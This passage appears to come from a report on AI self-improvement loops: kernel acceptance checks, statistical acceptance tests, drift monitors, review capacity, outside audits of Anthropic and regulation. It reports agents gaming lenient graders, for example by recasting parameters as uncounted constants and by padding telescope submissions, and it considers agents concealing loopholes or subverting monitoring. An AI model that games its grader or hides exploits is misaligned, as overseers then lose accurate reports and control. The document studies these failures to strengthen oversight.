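Ganesan added a spending cap for each run after one agent spent $7.15 in 40 minutes and pushed a $10 session to $13.88. The kernel checks the cap, normally $4, before each call to the language model, so a run can still exceed it by the cost of one call.

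A proposed change to the genome has to pass these checks:

1. The kernel rejects the change if it touches anything outside the genome, alters a protected file by a single byte, or affects more than 12 files.
2. It runs the new version on three tasks of the kind used for development and two held-out tasks.
3. It rejects the change if either group's score falls by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
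4. If the gain is larger than 0.3, it holds the change for a person to review.
5. Otherwise it activates the change and keeps the old version for rollback.

Ganesan reports only one change that reached grading. The system had written itself four pieces of advice from its first 16 runs, such as trying a restricted search for a minute before committing a large budget to it. With this advice, the development score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000. But the cost roughly doubled, from $2.72 to $5.50, so the kernel rejected the change.

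This example shows the cost limit working once but provides very little evidence about the other checks. The change touched no protected files, its gain was far too small to need review, and the kernel never activated it, so there was nothing to roll back. The held-out tasks could have revealed harm but not improvement, because the current version already had a perfect score on them. An operator who copies the design should test the unused checks with planted changes, such as one that edits the grader, one that produces a suspiciously large gain, and a deliberately bad version to roll back.

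### What the Infinity Machine achieved

The system worked on fourteen problems in October 2026, for about $180 in model use. Ganesan reports four results that beat published records in quantum information. For example, the system found a circuit for preparing a particular error-corrected state with 44 gates in 6 layers, while the best published 44-gate circuit had 8 layers. All four results came from the original genome, so self-improvement contributed nothing to them. Ganesan's own changes mattered more. After the system found nothing in its first session on one of the four problems, he rewrote its menu of search strategies for mathematics, and it broke the record in the next session.

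Ganesan's claims of record-breaking solutions are the easiest to check, because he published the solutions with the programs that check them. He checked one solution with the previous record holders' program, which he ran himself. The files for a chip-design result and three fully autonomous runs are not yet public, so those claims rest on his account. His statement that no agent tried to escape its container or read hidden data also rests on his account, and he says he did not search the logs systematically for such attempts.

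One person, Ganesan, also chose the problems, wrote most of the graders, fixed their bugs and verified the results. The kernel protected the grader from the agents, but nobody independent checked it for Ganesan's mistakes.

### A protected grader can still be wrong

Agents exploited lenient graders four times, usually within one round. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that adds ten-digit numbers. After agents found a legitimate solution with five adjustable numbers, they claimed in the next session to need only one, but they had rewritten the other four as fixed constants, which the grader didn't count. In another task, agents searching telescope data for planets submitted 240 single dips in starlight because the grader didn't limit credit for them.

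Hiding data did not prevent this. An earlier list of supposed discoveries from the telescope task scored 94.5 on the public data and 77.5 on the hidden data. A stricter grader cut these scores to 30.5 and 21.75. The hidden score had been inflated too, because the original grader applied the same faulty rules to both sets of data. Of the 39 runs that appeared to improve on their starting solution, eight owed some or all of their gain to a grader that Ganesan later corrected.

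In two of the four cases, the agents described the loophole in their own notes or reports, which is a good reason to read a sample of those documents. This check is weak, though, because an agent concealing a loophole would presumably not mention it there.

In autonomous mode, the system writes its own graders. The kernel runs each grader on cases with known results, and a second agent looks for wrong answers that the grader accepts. After the search, another agent checks the final solution without seeing the grader. In the first autonomous run, the second agent found that the record to beat was 223, not 215, which prevented a false claim of a discovery.

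But all these checks missed a reversed score in the next run. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The grader gave 186 comparisons a score of 1.0 and the record 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored 0.364, and the system would have discarded it as a step backwards. No agent found a new record, so the mistake did no damage. Running the grader on two known solutions and checking that the better one scored higher would have caught the mistake.

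### From proof to statistical evidence

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) accepts a change to itself only if it can formally prove that making the change is more useful than carrying on as before and searching for further proofs. Wu, Yin and colleagues note in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) that such a proof can allow for uncertainty by reasoning about probabilities. The practical difficulty is obtaining a good enough mathematical model of a complex learning system, and then a proof about it.

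Their Statistical Gödel Machine accepts a change if a statistical test shows that the new version is better at a stated task. A test can be wrong, so the operator sets a total error budget δ, the greatest acceptable chance of admitting even one useless or harmful change during the whole run. Test number *k* gets a share α_k of this budget, and the shares must satisfy

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances of each error, so it stays within δ even if the tests are related. Each test must still be valid given everything the loop has already learned.

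If the operator knows the number of tests in advance, each test can get an equal share of the budget δ. Otherwise, test *k* can get δ / (k(k + 1)). If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

The protected part of the system must therefore contain the acceptance program and the record of the budget, as well as the grader and test data. The loop must freeze the candidate and reserve its share of the budget before anyone sees a result, and failed or interrupted tests must also count against the budget. Otherwise an operator could restart the program after each failure and quietly get another 5%.

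Wu and colleagues used an image classifier to demonstrate one accepted change and one rejected change. In each round, they trained three versions with different settings and chose the one that did best on development images as the candidate. They then compared the candidate with the current version on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the current version was right on 954, so the loop installed the candidate. The second candidate had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but in the new comparison only the candidate was right on 401 draws and only the current version was right on 405, so the loop kept the current version.

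Two decisions show that the procedure can run, but provide little evidence about its error rate over many decisions. The revised paper also no longer counts two earlier experiments as certified improvements, because their graphs did not support that label.

### Eighty changes and a 5% budget

Suppose the coding agent's 80 variants are all useless, and the operator tests each one at the 5% level. About four will pass, and the chance that at least one does is 98%. Testing each variant at the 0.0625% level (5% divided by 80) keeps the chance of accepting any of them at 5% or less.

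The stricter level makes real improvements harder to accept. If the operator tests the two versions independently on 500 tasks each, and both solve about half, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.2 points. To pass at the 0.0625% level, the new version needs a measured gain of about 3.2 standard errors, or about 10 points.

Testing both versions on the same tasks helps a great deal, because tasks that both solve or both fail reveal nothing about which is better. If only one version succeeds on a share *d* of *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference is roughly

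√(d / n).

If two versions each succeed on half the tasks, independently of each other, they disagree on half the tasks, and the standard error is again 3.2 points. Versions of the same agent usually disagree much less. If they disagree on 20% of 500 tasks, the standard error is 2 points.

Wu and colleagues use an exact test that counts the tasks only the new version solves (*W*) and those only the old version solves (*L*), then calculates the probability of getting at least *W* heads in *W* + *L* fair coin tosses. If only one version solves each of 100 tasks, the new version must solve at least 67 of them to pass at the 0.0625% level. That minimum is a net gain of 34 tasks, or 6.8 percentage points.

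| How the operator tests the two versions | Gain needed at 5% per test | Gain needed with the 5% divided by 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, on 500 tasks each | 5.2 points | 10.2 points |
| On the same 500 tasks, with 20% disagreement | 3.6 points | 6.8 points |
| On the same 500 tasks, with 10% disagreement | 2.8 points | 4.8 points |

Even with paired tests, dividing the false-positive budget leads to many good changes being rejected. If the two versions' results differ on 20% of tasks, a variant that is truly 5 points better passes about 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, but about 20% of the time at the divided level.

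The operator can recover some of this power by testing fewer candidates. If the operator uses the 60 development tasks to choose ten variants and runs only those on the 500 tasks, each is tested at a significance level of 0.5%. The required gain falls to 5.6 points, and the 5-point improvement passes about 42% of the time. Some good variants will fail the preliminary test, but the operator runs 70 fewer large tests.

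The choice of statistical method matters as much as the budget. One general-purpose formula in the paper, a Hoeffding bound, accepts a change only if the average paired gain exceeds

√(2 log(1/α) / n).

For the coding agent with a divided budget, this comes to 17 points. The exact test needs only 6.8 points because it accounts for most tasks ending in a tie.

### Is a total error budget worth it?

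A total budget does not always lead to a better system. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, a loop adjusted a program for numerical integration over 40 rounds. When the loop accepted every change that looked good on eight samples, it accepted at least one that didn't help in 76.5% of runs. With a total budget, it accepted no such changes in 2,000 runs and solved 77.7% of tasks instead of 75.8%, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. When it tested each change at the ordinary 5% level, it also accepted no such changes and solved about as many tasks, with fewer evaluations than under the total budget.

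In four other simulations, the total budget cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But it also accepted fewer real improvements, cost more and ended with a worse system every time. Almost all the mistakes it prevented were accepting changes that had no effect, not harmful ones. The total budget is therefore a poor choice for a loop whose changes are easy to undo.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose limiting the share of accepted changes that are bad instead of the chance of accepting any. Their method, TRUST, also saves tests by adding up evidence task by task. A simple version of this idea starts the evidence at 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ when only the new version succeeds and by 1 − λ when only the old one does:

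evidence = (1 + λ)^W × (1 − λ)^L.

The loop accepts the change once the evidence reaches 1/α. At the 5% level with λ = 0.25, the evidence has to reach 20, which takes 14 wins without a loss. The operator may check after every task, whereas the coin-toss test is valid only for a number of tasks fixed in advance. In return for this flexibility, the loop needs stronger results to accept a change. A result of 67 wins and 33 losses passes the coin-toss test at the 0.0625% level, but raises the evidence only to about 230, short of the required 1,600.

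Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with other acceptance tests on three sets of question-answering and programming tasks, using two models. They ran each loop for 30 rounds and repeated it five times. The table shows averages over the six combinations of task set and model.

| Acceptance test | Final gain | Accepted changes that did not help | Largest fall during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 5.0 points |
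| Separate error limit for each change (PACE) | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 0.01 points |
| Total error budget, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% | 0 points |
| Total error budget, Bernstein test | 0 points | 0% | 0 points |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 0.05 points |

The tests with a total budget accepted only three changes across all their runs. This is strong evidence against using those particular tests when there are few tasks to measure with, but not against every total budget, because the exact paired test is much less demanding.

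Accepting every change that raised the score finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST, although nearly half the accepted changes did not help. These agents had a lot of room to improve, so the good changes outweighed the bad ones. The balance would be worse near a plateau, where fewer changes help. If only 4 of the coding agent's 80 variants helped, a test with a 5% false-positive rate that accepted 3 of them would also accept about 4 of the 76 useless ones, so more than half of the accepted changes would be useless.

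TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With the settings in the experiment, the guarantee is only that on average no more than 30% of accepted changes will lose 10 points or more, and it depends on an assumption about the effect of reusing test tasks. Gao and colleagues were testing their own method, and it beat PACE by 2.4 points in final gain, so an operator could reasonably choose PACE, the simpler test.

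### How locked tasks wear out

The 500 locked tasks stop being a fair test once their results influence the next proposal. Even "accepted" or "rejected" gives the loop some information, and over many rounds it can learn what suits those particular tasks. If an operator kept the best of 80 useless variants on the 500 tasks, luck alone would add about 5 points to that variant's score. Dividing the error budget by 80 corrects for making 80 comparisons, but not for candidates the loop has tailored to the test.

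Testing every variant on 500 new tasks would solve this but require 40,000 tasks. If only ten variants reached the locked test, 5,000 would be enough. Wu and colleagues compromised for their image classifier by drawing a new random sample from the same large pool after fixing each candidate. This supports a claim about accuracy on that pool, but not on images outside it.

TRUST instead requires more evidence when it reuses a task. When Gao and colleagues left out this correction in one set of experiments, 23% of accepted changes did not help. At the strongest setting they tried, all accepted changes helped, but a middle setting gave the highest final gain. They have no method for choosing the right setting from the data, so the correction reduces the need for new tasks but does not remove it.

 

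### Monitoring drift

An acceptance test looks only at the scores it receives, so a separate monitor has to watch for changes in other behaviour. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built one for a model that repeatedly revised its answers to programming, mathematics and factual questions. Their Goal Drift Index combines four kinds of change, with these weights:

- meaning, 0.38
- the statistical distribution of outputs, 0.29
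- structure and format, 0.21
- vocabulary, 0.12

The loop stops if the index passes 0.44. It also stops if an answer breaks every rule on a fixed list, if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains gets too high, if quality changes by less than 0.01 for three rounds in a row, or if it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

Across 189 tasks, quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% on factual questions. The average index stayed below the threshold in all three areas, but separate rule checks found 170 violations on the factual questions, including 91 fabrications. The index was therefore a poor guide to the most important failures on those questions, and the rule checks were more useful.

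An index like this can miss a serious change partly because of its weights. Suppose it is a weighted sum of four scores between 0 and 1. If the meaning changes by 0.9 and the other three change by 0.1 each, the total is only about 0.40. A new answer could give the opposite advice in the same style and stay below the threshold.

The paper's reporting is also unreliable. It gives the share of tasks that levelled off, 173 of 189, as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and the number of calibration tasks as both 6 and 18. Its results are at most a reason to try the idea.

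A direct test of a known risk is easier to interpret, though it covers only behaviour that someone has thought to test. Suppose the original coding agent refuses 99% of harmful requests. An operator could give each accepted version 100 such requests and halt the loop if that version complies with six or more. An unchanged agent would trigger a halt about once in 2,000 checks, while an agent whose refusal rate had fallen to 90% would trigger one 94% of the time.

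Each new version should be compared with the original. If each version may be slightly worse than the last, small losses can add up without any single change failing the check. The Infinity Machine lets a held-out score fall by up to 0.03 per change, so ten accepted changes could in principle lower it by 0.3. Wu and colleagues cite research on medical prediction software in which this problem is called bio-creep.

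### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improving systems could change far faster than people can audit or understand them, and that sandboxes and controlled tests may become harder to maintain as the systems become more capable. If a reviewer needs half an hour per change, reviewing the coding agent's 80 variants would take a full working week, and a loop running overnight could produce another 80 by morning.

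People don't need to read the rejected variants, so a loop whose reviewer can handle eight changes a day can still test hundreds of candidates, as long as it accepts no more than eight a day. The operator can enforce this by pausing the loop when too many accepted changes are waiting for review. The Infinity Machine's limit of 12 files per change also helps, though a limit on the number of lines would help more.

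Reading only a sample of accepted changes is much riskier than reading all of them. If 5 of 200 accepted changes are harmful, a reviewer who reads a random 20 has about a 59% chance of missing all five. Reviewers should therefore always read changes that affect permissions, network access, logging or tests, and use random samples only for the rest.

Unusually large gains are also worth checking, but a threshold of 0.3 would miss a lot of cheating. In the earlier example, the version that cheated on 15 tasks out of 100 scored only 10 points more than the honest one. The operator could set the threshold just above the largest gain from an earlier honest change, and accept some false alarms.

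Careful reading can still miss a harmful change, such as the innocent-looking workflow that made one agent refuse fewer harmful requests. When a loop changes the weights, the operator has no edit to read and must rely on behavioural tests, isolation and rollback. The objection is therefore much stronger for loops that retrain a model than for those that make a few short edits to its scaffold each day.

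## Outside review, stopping rules and law

Every safeguard described so far depends on an operator who applies it competently and reports the results honestly. An outside reviewer can check both, but needs more than the operator's own report. Anthropic, for example, failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier that helped protect against chemical and biological misuse, and disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A reviewer could not have found the gap by reading earlier reports, because their writers did not know about it, but might have found it by testing the classifier or reading its logs.

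### What a reviewer needs to see

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows what good access looks like and where it can fall short. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes METR's summary of the access it received.

| What a reviewer needs | Why | What METR received |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and work records | Staff may misremember how much the AI did | Code volumes, spending on agents, internal documents on autonomous research |
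| Results from unreleased models | A company uses its newest model before the public sees it | Benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks |
| Staff interviews | Numbers rarely explain themselves | About 15, on agreed topics that left out the most sensitive ones |
| The right to publish | Readers need to judge the evidence too | Freedom to state its conclusions, but not to print the evidence |

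Anthropic gave METR most of what it asked for but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers also spent a lot of time collecting data and doing analysis for METR. Their help must have saved weeks, but a reviewer who relies on a company's staff may never learn about records the staff don't mention. Asking for a random sample of raw logs would offer some protection against this.

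Anthropic's redactions made METR's right to publish the weakest part of the arrangement. METR published its overall conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text. Readers therefore know the conclusions and roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about how that evidence supports the conclusions. METR says readers have to rely on its word much more than is ideal.

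Other reviews have needed much less redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from misaligned agents working inside the companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This may be because evidence about what makes research faster is more useful to a competitor than evidence about misalignment risks.

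When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025, it also received a draft critique by the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. An internal critique is one of the most useful documents a reviewer can request, because its writers know the system and have already looked for weak points.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposes assessing each company periodically as a whole, instead of one model at a time. Periodic assessment suits self-improvement loops because they can change a scaffold many times between model releases.

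### Is the conclusion right, and does the evidence support it?

A reviewer has to answer these two questions separately, as METR did in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and that it would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had seen only the report.

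The staff survey that Anthropic cited was weakly designed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. A laboratory could then enter a dangerous period while still correctly reporting that no model could replace its researchers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. By then it had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about a model that many outsiders have used, but it would be very weak evidence about a model that only Anthropic's staff could use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the verdict did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which was already Anthropic's strongest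 model when the review came out.

Anthropic's August report still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. METR, which had also read a private version, criticised the public one for understating the acceleration. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR doubted the methodology of the company's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. The trend could still be worrying, because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though this was her personal reading of METR's findings and the company's policy.

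### Three companies, three thresholds

Anthropic's threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In the table, OpenAI's comparable definition comes from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's comes from its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI | Decisions by senior leaders and the board, with no automatic stop |
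| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until suitable safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |
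| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with higher security |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system stays out of use if nobody can make the case. Under an ordinary threshold, a system stays in use until somebody shows that it is dangerous.

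A laboratory whose progress had doubled could have crossed Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold but would still be far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's. According to FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's own thresholds as not reached.

Anthropic's definition is hard to apply because it has two parts, a speed and a cause. Suppose that "dramatically" means at least twice as fast as research would be without AI, which is the comparison the company made in its August report. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, as METR guesses, and the pace is *p* times the old one, then AI makes research

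p / (1 + 0.2(p − 1))

times as fast as it would otherwise be. At *p* = 2, this is the earlier figure of about 1.7, which is below the threshold. It reaches 2 when *p* is about 2.7, which is still within METR's range. But if the total pace only has to double, with AI causing most of the increase, Anthropic is already at the threshold. Cotra and the company could therefore accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether it had crossed.

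Measurement uncertainty creates a similar problem. The 95% interval for the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that applies only when the whole interval is above 2 would not have taken effect yet, but one that applies as soon as 2 is plausible would have. The second rule is better for an early warning, because a false alarm wastes some time, while a missed one could let the loop continue without adequate safeguards. A company should choose its rule before it sees the data.

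Hyperdimensional reports that in early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* adds that the company had not found that any current model was over the threshold, but was still evaluating the data. Anthropic admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately and might not notice a future one in time. It was considering policy changes to keep people in control of developing its most advanced models.

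The analysis McCandlish promised a few days later was to include where the company stood against the policy. However, crossing the threshold would not force the company to stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the current policy as a plan the company can change at any time. Its most important parts are risk reports every three to six months, a public safety roadmap, and points at which senior executives, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a big advance in capabilities.

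Earlier versions were stricter. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that in spring 2025, a model able to fully automate an entry-level Anthropic researcher's job would have triggered new security protections before release.

### What laboratories could report

A threshold is of little use if nobody collects the data that would show that it had been crossed. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting by leading laboratories on the share of research that AI does, the computing used for AI-directed experiments, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Anthropic's figure for the work that Claude "leads" is a partial exception, but the company rates itself and can stop publishing the figure at any time.

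In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed fourteen measures. Their central concept is the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved.

Suppose a company's agents produce 200 changes a week that need careful review, and its staff can review only 150, leaving 50 unreviewed. If the agents' output doubles and better tools let the staff review 250, the number left unreviewed rises to 150 a week. If the company reported only how many changes it reviewed, oversight would appear to be improving.

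| Measure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the choices that matter most |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether time saved by AI goes into checking its work |
| Later studies of how well oversight worked | How many faults got past the reviewers |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert the work | Whether containment and monitoring are failing |
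| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | How much damage a faulty agent could cause |
| Headcount, computing use and capital's share of spending | Whether machines are replacing researchers |
| Productivity in safety and other research, measured separately | Whether safety work is keeping up |

No single metric is enough. Greater use of AI in important decisions could be harmless if the decisions are good, but Chan and colleagues would be very concerned if defects in AI-generated work rose at the same time. They suggest companies start with permission lists and time records, which take less effort than rechecking old work for faults that reviewers missed.

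Some of this information is commercially valuable, so Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report it to governments in confidence, with perhaps only industry totals made public. Totals would show how fast the field is automating its research, but they could hide one company that had stopped checking its agents' work, so a regulator would still need to see each company's figures.

The list of permissions is particularly useful to an auditor. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and that anyone who compromised one could subtly influence later AI systems. The laboratory's tests of its next model might not reveal this influence, especially if the same agent had helped write them.

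### Anthropic's delay

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a simple stopping rule, promising to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the company dropped the promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said a commitment by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

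On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

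Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders cannot confirm that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for the share offering, well before the announcement. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved the date, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

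An outside reviewer could settle most of these doubts by recording the planned date, the conditions for resuming and the evidence that the company had met them. Without written conditions, it is hard to tell whether the company resumed because the work was finished or because it was tired of waiting.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading laboratory.

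These waits would slow research less than their length suggests, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model arrives every 60 days and makes research 25% faster than the last one. A 14-day wait would lose about three days of progress per model. A 60-day wait would keep the company always one model behind, working at 80% of the speed it could have reached. The better argument for waiting is that it gives people time to test a model before it can affect its successor. Two weeks is short for that, since METR needed 11 weeks for its assessment.

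### What the law can reach

Laws that apply only when a company releases a model can come too late for a self-improvement loop, which may run inside the company for months before any release. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But it leaves much of the framework's content to the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relates Nathan Calvin's objection that the framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal use. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

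The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and order the company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so it is less clear how far these powers extend to models a company uses only for its own research.

US federal policy still relies on companies to police themselves. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

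In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing covering automated research as well as weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his November essay, he also called for compulsory risk assessments, evaluators with "employee-like access" inside each company, and a power to block the training or release of models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities.

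thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts that it would constrain a company that wanted to evade it. Mowshowitz asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit embedded evaluators, but he reports that the access falls short of an employee's because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A legal right of access would help only if the law also settled what a company may withhold.

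People also disagree about whether a federal law should replace state laws. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden a significant part of them. In his November essay, Amodei argues that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that a company that follows them should still be open to lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care.

### Should AI research slow down?

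The main argument for slowing down is that AI could advance faster than governments and developers can respond. If a government takes a year to understand a new risk and respond, and AI progress doubles in speed, the response comes after what would once have been two years of progress. Anthropic told investors that AI could speed up its model development beyond the pace at which it can build and test safeguards. The company also admits that it might not notice the acceleration in time, which is a good reason to build in delays beforehand.

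AI may also help safety research less than it helps capabilities research. Chan and colleagues explain that safety is harder to measure, particularly if a system hides its misbehaviour. This is a serious concern because self-improvement loops have done best where a grader can check results quickly.

Competition is the main reason to want a law instead of voluntary restraint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's share-offering documents to mean that Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators but leaves any wider slowdown to the industry as a whole. In the same documents, Anthropic describes AI-driven research as necessary to keep up with rivals. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already make companies slow down with little preparation.

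Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because he believes AI can be made safely. Mowshowitz replies that America has a larger lead than Amodei suggests and other ways to hold China back. He adds that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be made safely. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

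Dean Ball argues against restricting the use of AI in AI research. He wants laws that keep people in control, but thinks a ban on weak recursion, in which AI is only a research tool, would do more harm than good. The same abilities that could help someone make a weapon could also produce new medicines and materials, and an AI system that finds a software flaw may have found one that an enemy already knows about.

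Ball's strongest point is that safety work needs AI too. Companies use it to monitor agents, defend their networks and study how models work. If agents produce 200 changes a week, a rule against using AI to review them would widen the oversight gap. His proposals also overlap with those of people who want to slow AI development. He supports embedded evaluators, audits, strong security, and disclosure of incidents in which an AI system escaped control, even when no harm resulted.

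The remaining disagreement is about whether checks are enough when progress is fast. Further delay adds little if a company can test each model properly before that model helps to build the next one. But if testing takes longer than the interval between models, some delay is needed to avoid using models that nobody has finished testing. The evidence from 2026 suggests that testing was not keeping up with new models at Anthropic. METR's May review did not cover the company's most capable model, and three newer internal models had followed by October.

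Writing the rule is harder. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety research, but Ball notes that work on alignment and on understanding models can also make them more capable. An auditor would have to judge the purpose of each project, and for now the company decides which projects qualify. Banning all use of a new model until it passes specified tests would be much easier to audit, since the logs show whether anyone ran it, but it would also keep the best available tool from safety researchers. A workable compromise would be to let a small, named group use the new model for safety work during the wait, on separate machines whose logs an outside evaluator can read.
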